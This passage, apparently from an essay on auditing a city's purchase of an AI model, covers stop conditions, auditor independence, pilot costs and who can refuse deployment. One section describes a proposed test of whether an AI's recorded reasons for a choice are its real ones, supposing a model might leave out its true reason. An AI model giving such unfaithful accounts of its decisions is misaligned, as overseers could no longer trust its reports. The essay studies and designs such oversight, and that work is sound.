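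The city also needs a stop condition. Suppose a better model costs as much as 100 visits, so it has to succeed on at least 24% of visits to be worth using. The city makes 125 visits a quarter and agrees to suspend the model after any quarter with fewer than 30 successes. A model with a true success rate of 30% would have about a 6% chance of failing this test in any quarter. The city could wait for two bad quarters in a row, but then a model that had really got worse would run longer. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, also proposes suspending a system whenever the data it needs is missing.

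A stop condition is easier to write than to act on. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor and retire models in practice. The auditor should check that a named person can suspend the system and that enough staff remain to do the work without it.

### What would have changed the decision?

Lumbroso, who discussed Virginia's sentencing checklist, proposed in October 2026 that whoever delegates should state, for every important choice, what would have changed it, in a form someone else can test. For instance, the city might record that it chose the better model because it expected success on 30% of visits, and that it would have kept the simple rule if it had expected less than 24%.

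"If we are wrong, we will have wasted the licence fee" looks similar, but it describes the cost of a mistake rather than what would have led the city to choose differently. This error is easy to make; an audit of ten such statements from Lumbroso's own work found that all ten described a cost.

A stated condition may still be invented, so Lumbroso adds a reconstruction test for choices made by AI. In his example, an AI model recommends a way to keep people logged in to a phone app. According to its record, it would have chosen another method if the security team had needed to be able to cut someone off at their next request. A reader who sees only the record predicts how the model would respond to different changes in the facts. For example, adding that security requirement should change its choice, but a new colour scheme shouldn't. The tester then gives the same model the original brief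 without the record, once unchanged and once with each change. If the model's choices don't match the predictions, the record may have left out the real reason, or the model may behave erratically.

Lumbroso hasn't yet run this test on any case. Even a record that passes may rely on wrong facts, because the test checks only whether the record predicts the model's choices.

A pilot can test city officials in a similar way, even though they can't forget their decision and make it again. Suppose the city has written down its 24% condition, the pilot fails to meet it with a result of 22%, and the director buys the model anyway. Then the recorded reason was probably not her actual reason, and the council can ask her to explain the purchase.

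### Reasons written for the auditor

Officials who have to justify a decision may write whatever they think the auditor wants to hear. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of psychological experiments, which Lumbroso cites, suggests that people tend to think more self-critically if they learn, before deciding, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. If they find out afterwards, they are more likely to look for ways to defend what they have already done.

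The city should therefore start its justification before it chooses a vendor. If the criteria are public, officials can work out the auditor's views, and some will still write to please. The best protection is to ask for claims that the facts can contradict. For example, a department with 44 successful visits would have to falsify its records to show 60, whereas it could reword a statement of purpose to suit the auditor.

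A related worry is that an audit could become box-ticking. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst points out that impact assessments depend on expertise and information that only a project's creators have. Companies therefore have a lot of discretion over how they do them, and their incentives can undermine a system that relies on their good faith. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that lets others judge whether its decision-making was adequate. The city's signed form saying "pilot completed" is only evidence that it followed a process, while its 400 visit records help others judge the decision itself. An auditor who can count those records again and call back 20 of the households doesn't have to rely on the city's good faith. This takes more work than reading a form, so it is better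 to test a few important claims than to ask 100 questions and check none of the answers.

The auditor may have a reason not to look too closely. Canadian departments choose their own peer reviewers and may pay them. In medicine, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 AI products that analyse images of the eye and found that only 38% of the 131 studies of these products were independent of the manufacturer. Seven products had no published, peer-reviewed evidence that they worked.

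There is good evidence that auditors' conflicts of interest can be fixed. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. A group of cities could pay AI auditors from a shared fund in the same way.

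### Is it worth the wait?

Results from a pilot may not hold after deployment. Staff may be more careful when they know they are being studied, and organisations that volunteer for a trial may be unusually well prepared. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 81% of 86 trials reported positive results on their main measure. That is encouraging, but researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing trials.

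Each test should justify only the next step. *MetaRoute-Bench* recommends replaying past cases, then running the system silently, then allowing it only low-risk tasks under strict limits, and finally running a randomised comparison where possible. Prospective benchmarking then continues the comparison in ordinary use.

Auditing a justification takes time. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that accumulated requirements for records and reasons have made government less comprehensible and less effective. A badly designed audit could add to that burden.

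The city can estimate how many households it would miss because of a delay. Suppose the vendor wants a five-year contract at the price of 100 visits a year. If the model succeeds on 30% of visits, delaying it for a one-year pilot means finding 30 fewer households, as in the earlier example of delay. If it succeeds on 22%, it finds 10 fewer households a year than the simple rule would with the same money, so a pilot that keeps the city out of the contract lets it find 50 more over five years. Assuming the pilot gives the right answer, it is worth the delay only if the city thinks there is more than a three in eight chance that the vendor's claim is that far wrong.

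So the objection has some force, and the city shouldn't spend a year testing every cheap and reversible tool. It could also let the model choose half the visits from the start, under a contract that the city can end. If the model is good, this would reduce the loss from delay by about half. A scheme like Robodebt could send thousands of people false debts within weeks, so a few months of testing would have been a small burden by comparison.

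### Who could refuse?

An audit achieves little if the city can still buy the model after learning that the claim failed. The official who approves the purchase could refuse it without any new law, but she may be the person who proposed the purchase.

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations drop AI projects. They grouped the reasons into ethical concerns, feedback from the people involved, technical difficulties, changes within the organisation, lack of resources, and legal worries. They found that the reasons often had little to do with ethics. This suggests giving the audit to whoever controls the money. A finance director who can't pay the vendor until an auditor accepts the evidence could stop the city's model simply because the alternative would find more households than the model's 110.

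Engstrom and Ho consider an oversight board that might include senior staff, academics and groups such as disability rights organisations. The board would see projects before and after launch, but it would take up staff time and would only make recommendations, like the ethics committee of West Midlands Police. They also suggest that the US Congress could require benchmarking, or tell courts to defer more to agencies that do it well. Courts could also treat decisions made with an untested system as arbitrary, but only after somebody sues. Engstrom and Ho expect little from voluntary benchmarking, because agencies have more reason to advertise successes than to look for failures.

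It makes sense to divide the power to refuse by type of claim. An auditor should check the statistics, such as whether a figure is 22% or 30%, but has no special right to decide whether the city should rank families by their debts. The elected council should decide that and leave the statistics to the auditor. The model would need approval from both. In a German firm, the works council could take the elected council's place. For a library that wants software to waive late fees, approval from a manager who didn't choose the software would be enough.

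The auditor and the council should have a deadline, and the model should stay off until both have answered. If they refuse, they should publish their reasons too, because the households will depend on the existing method, which may never have passed an audit.
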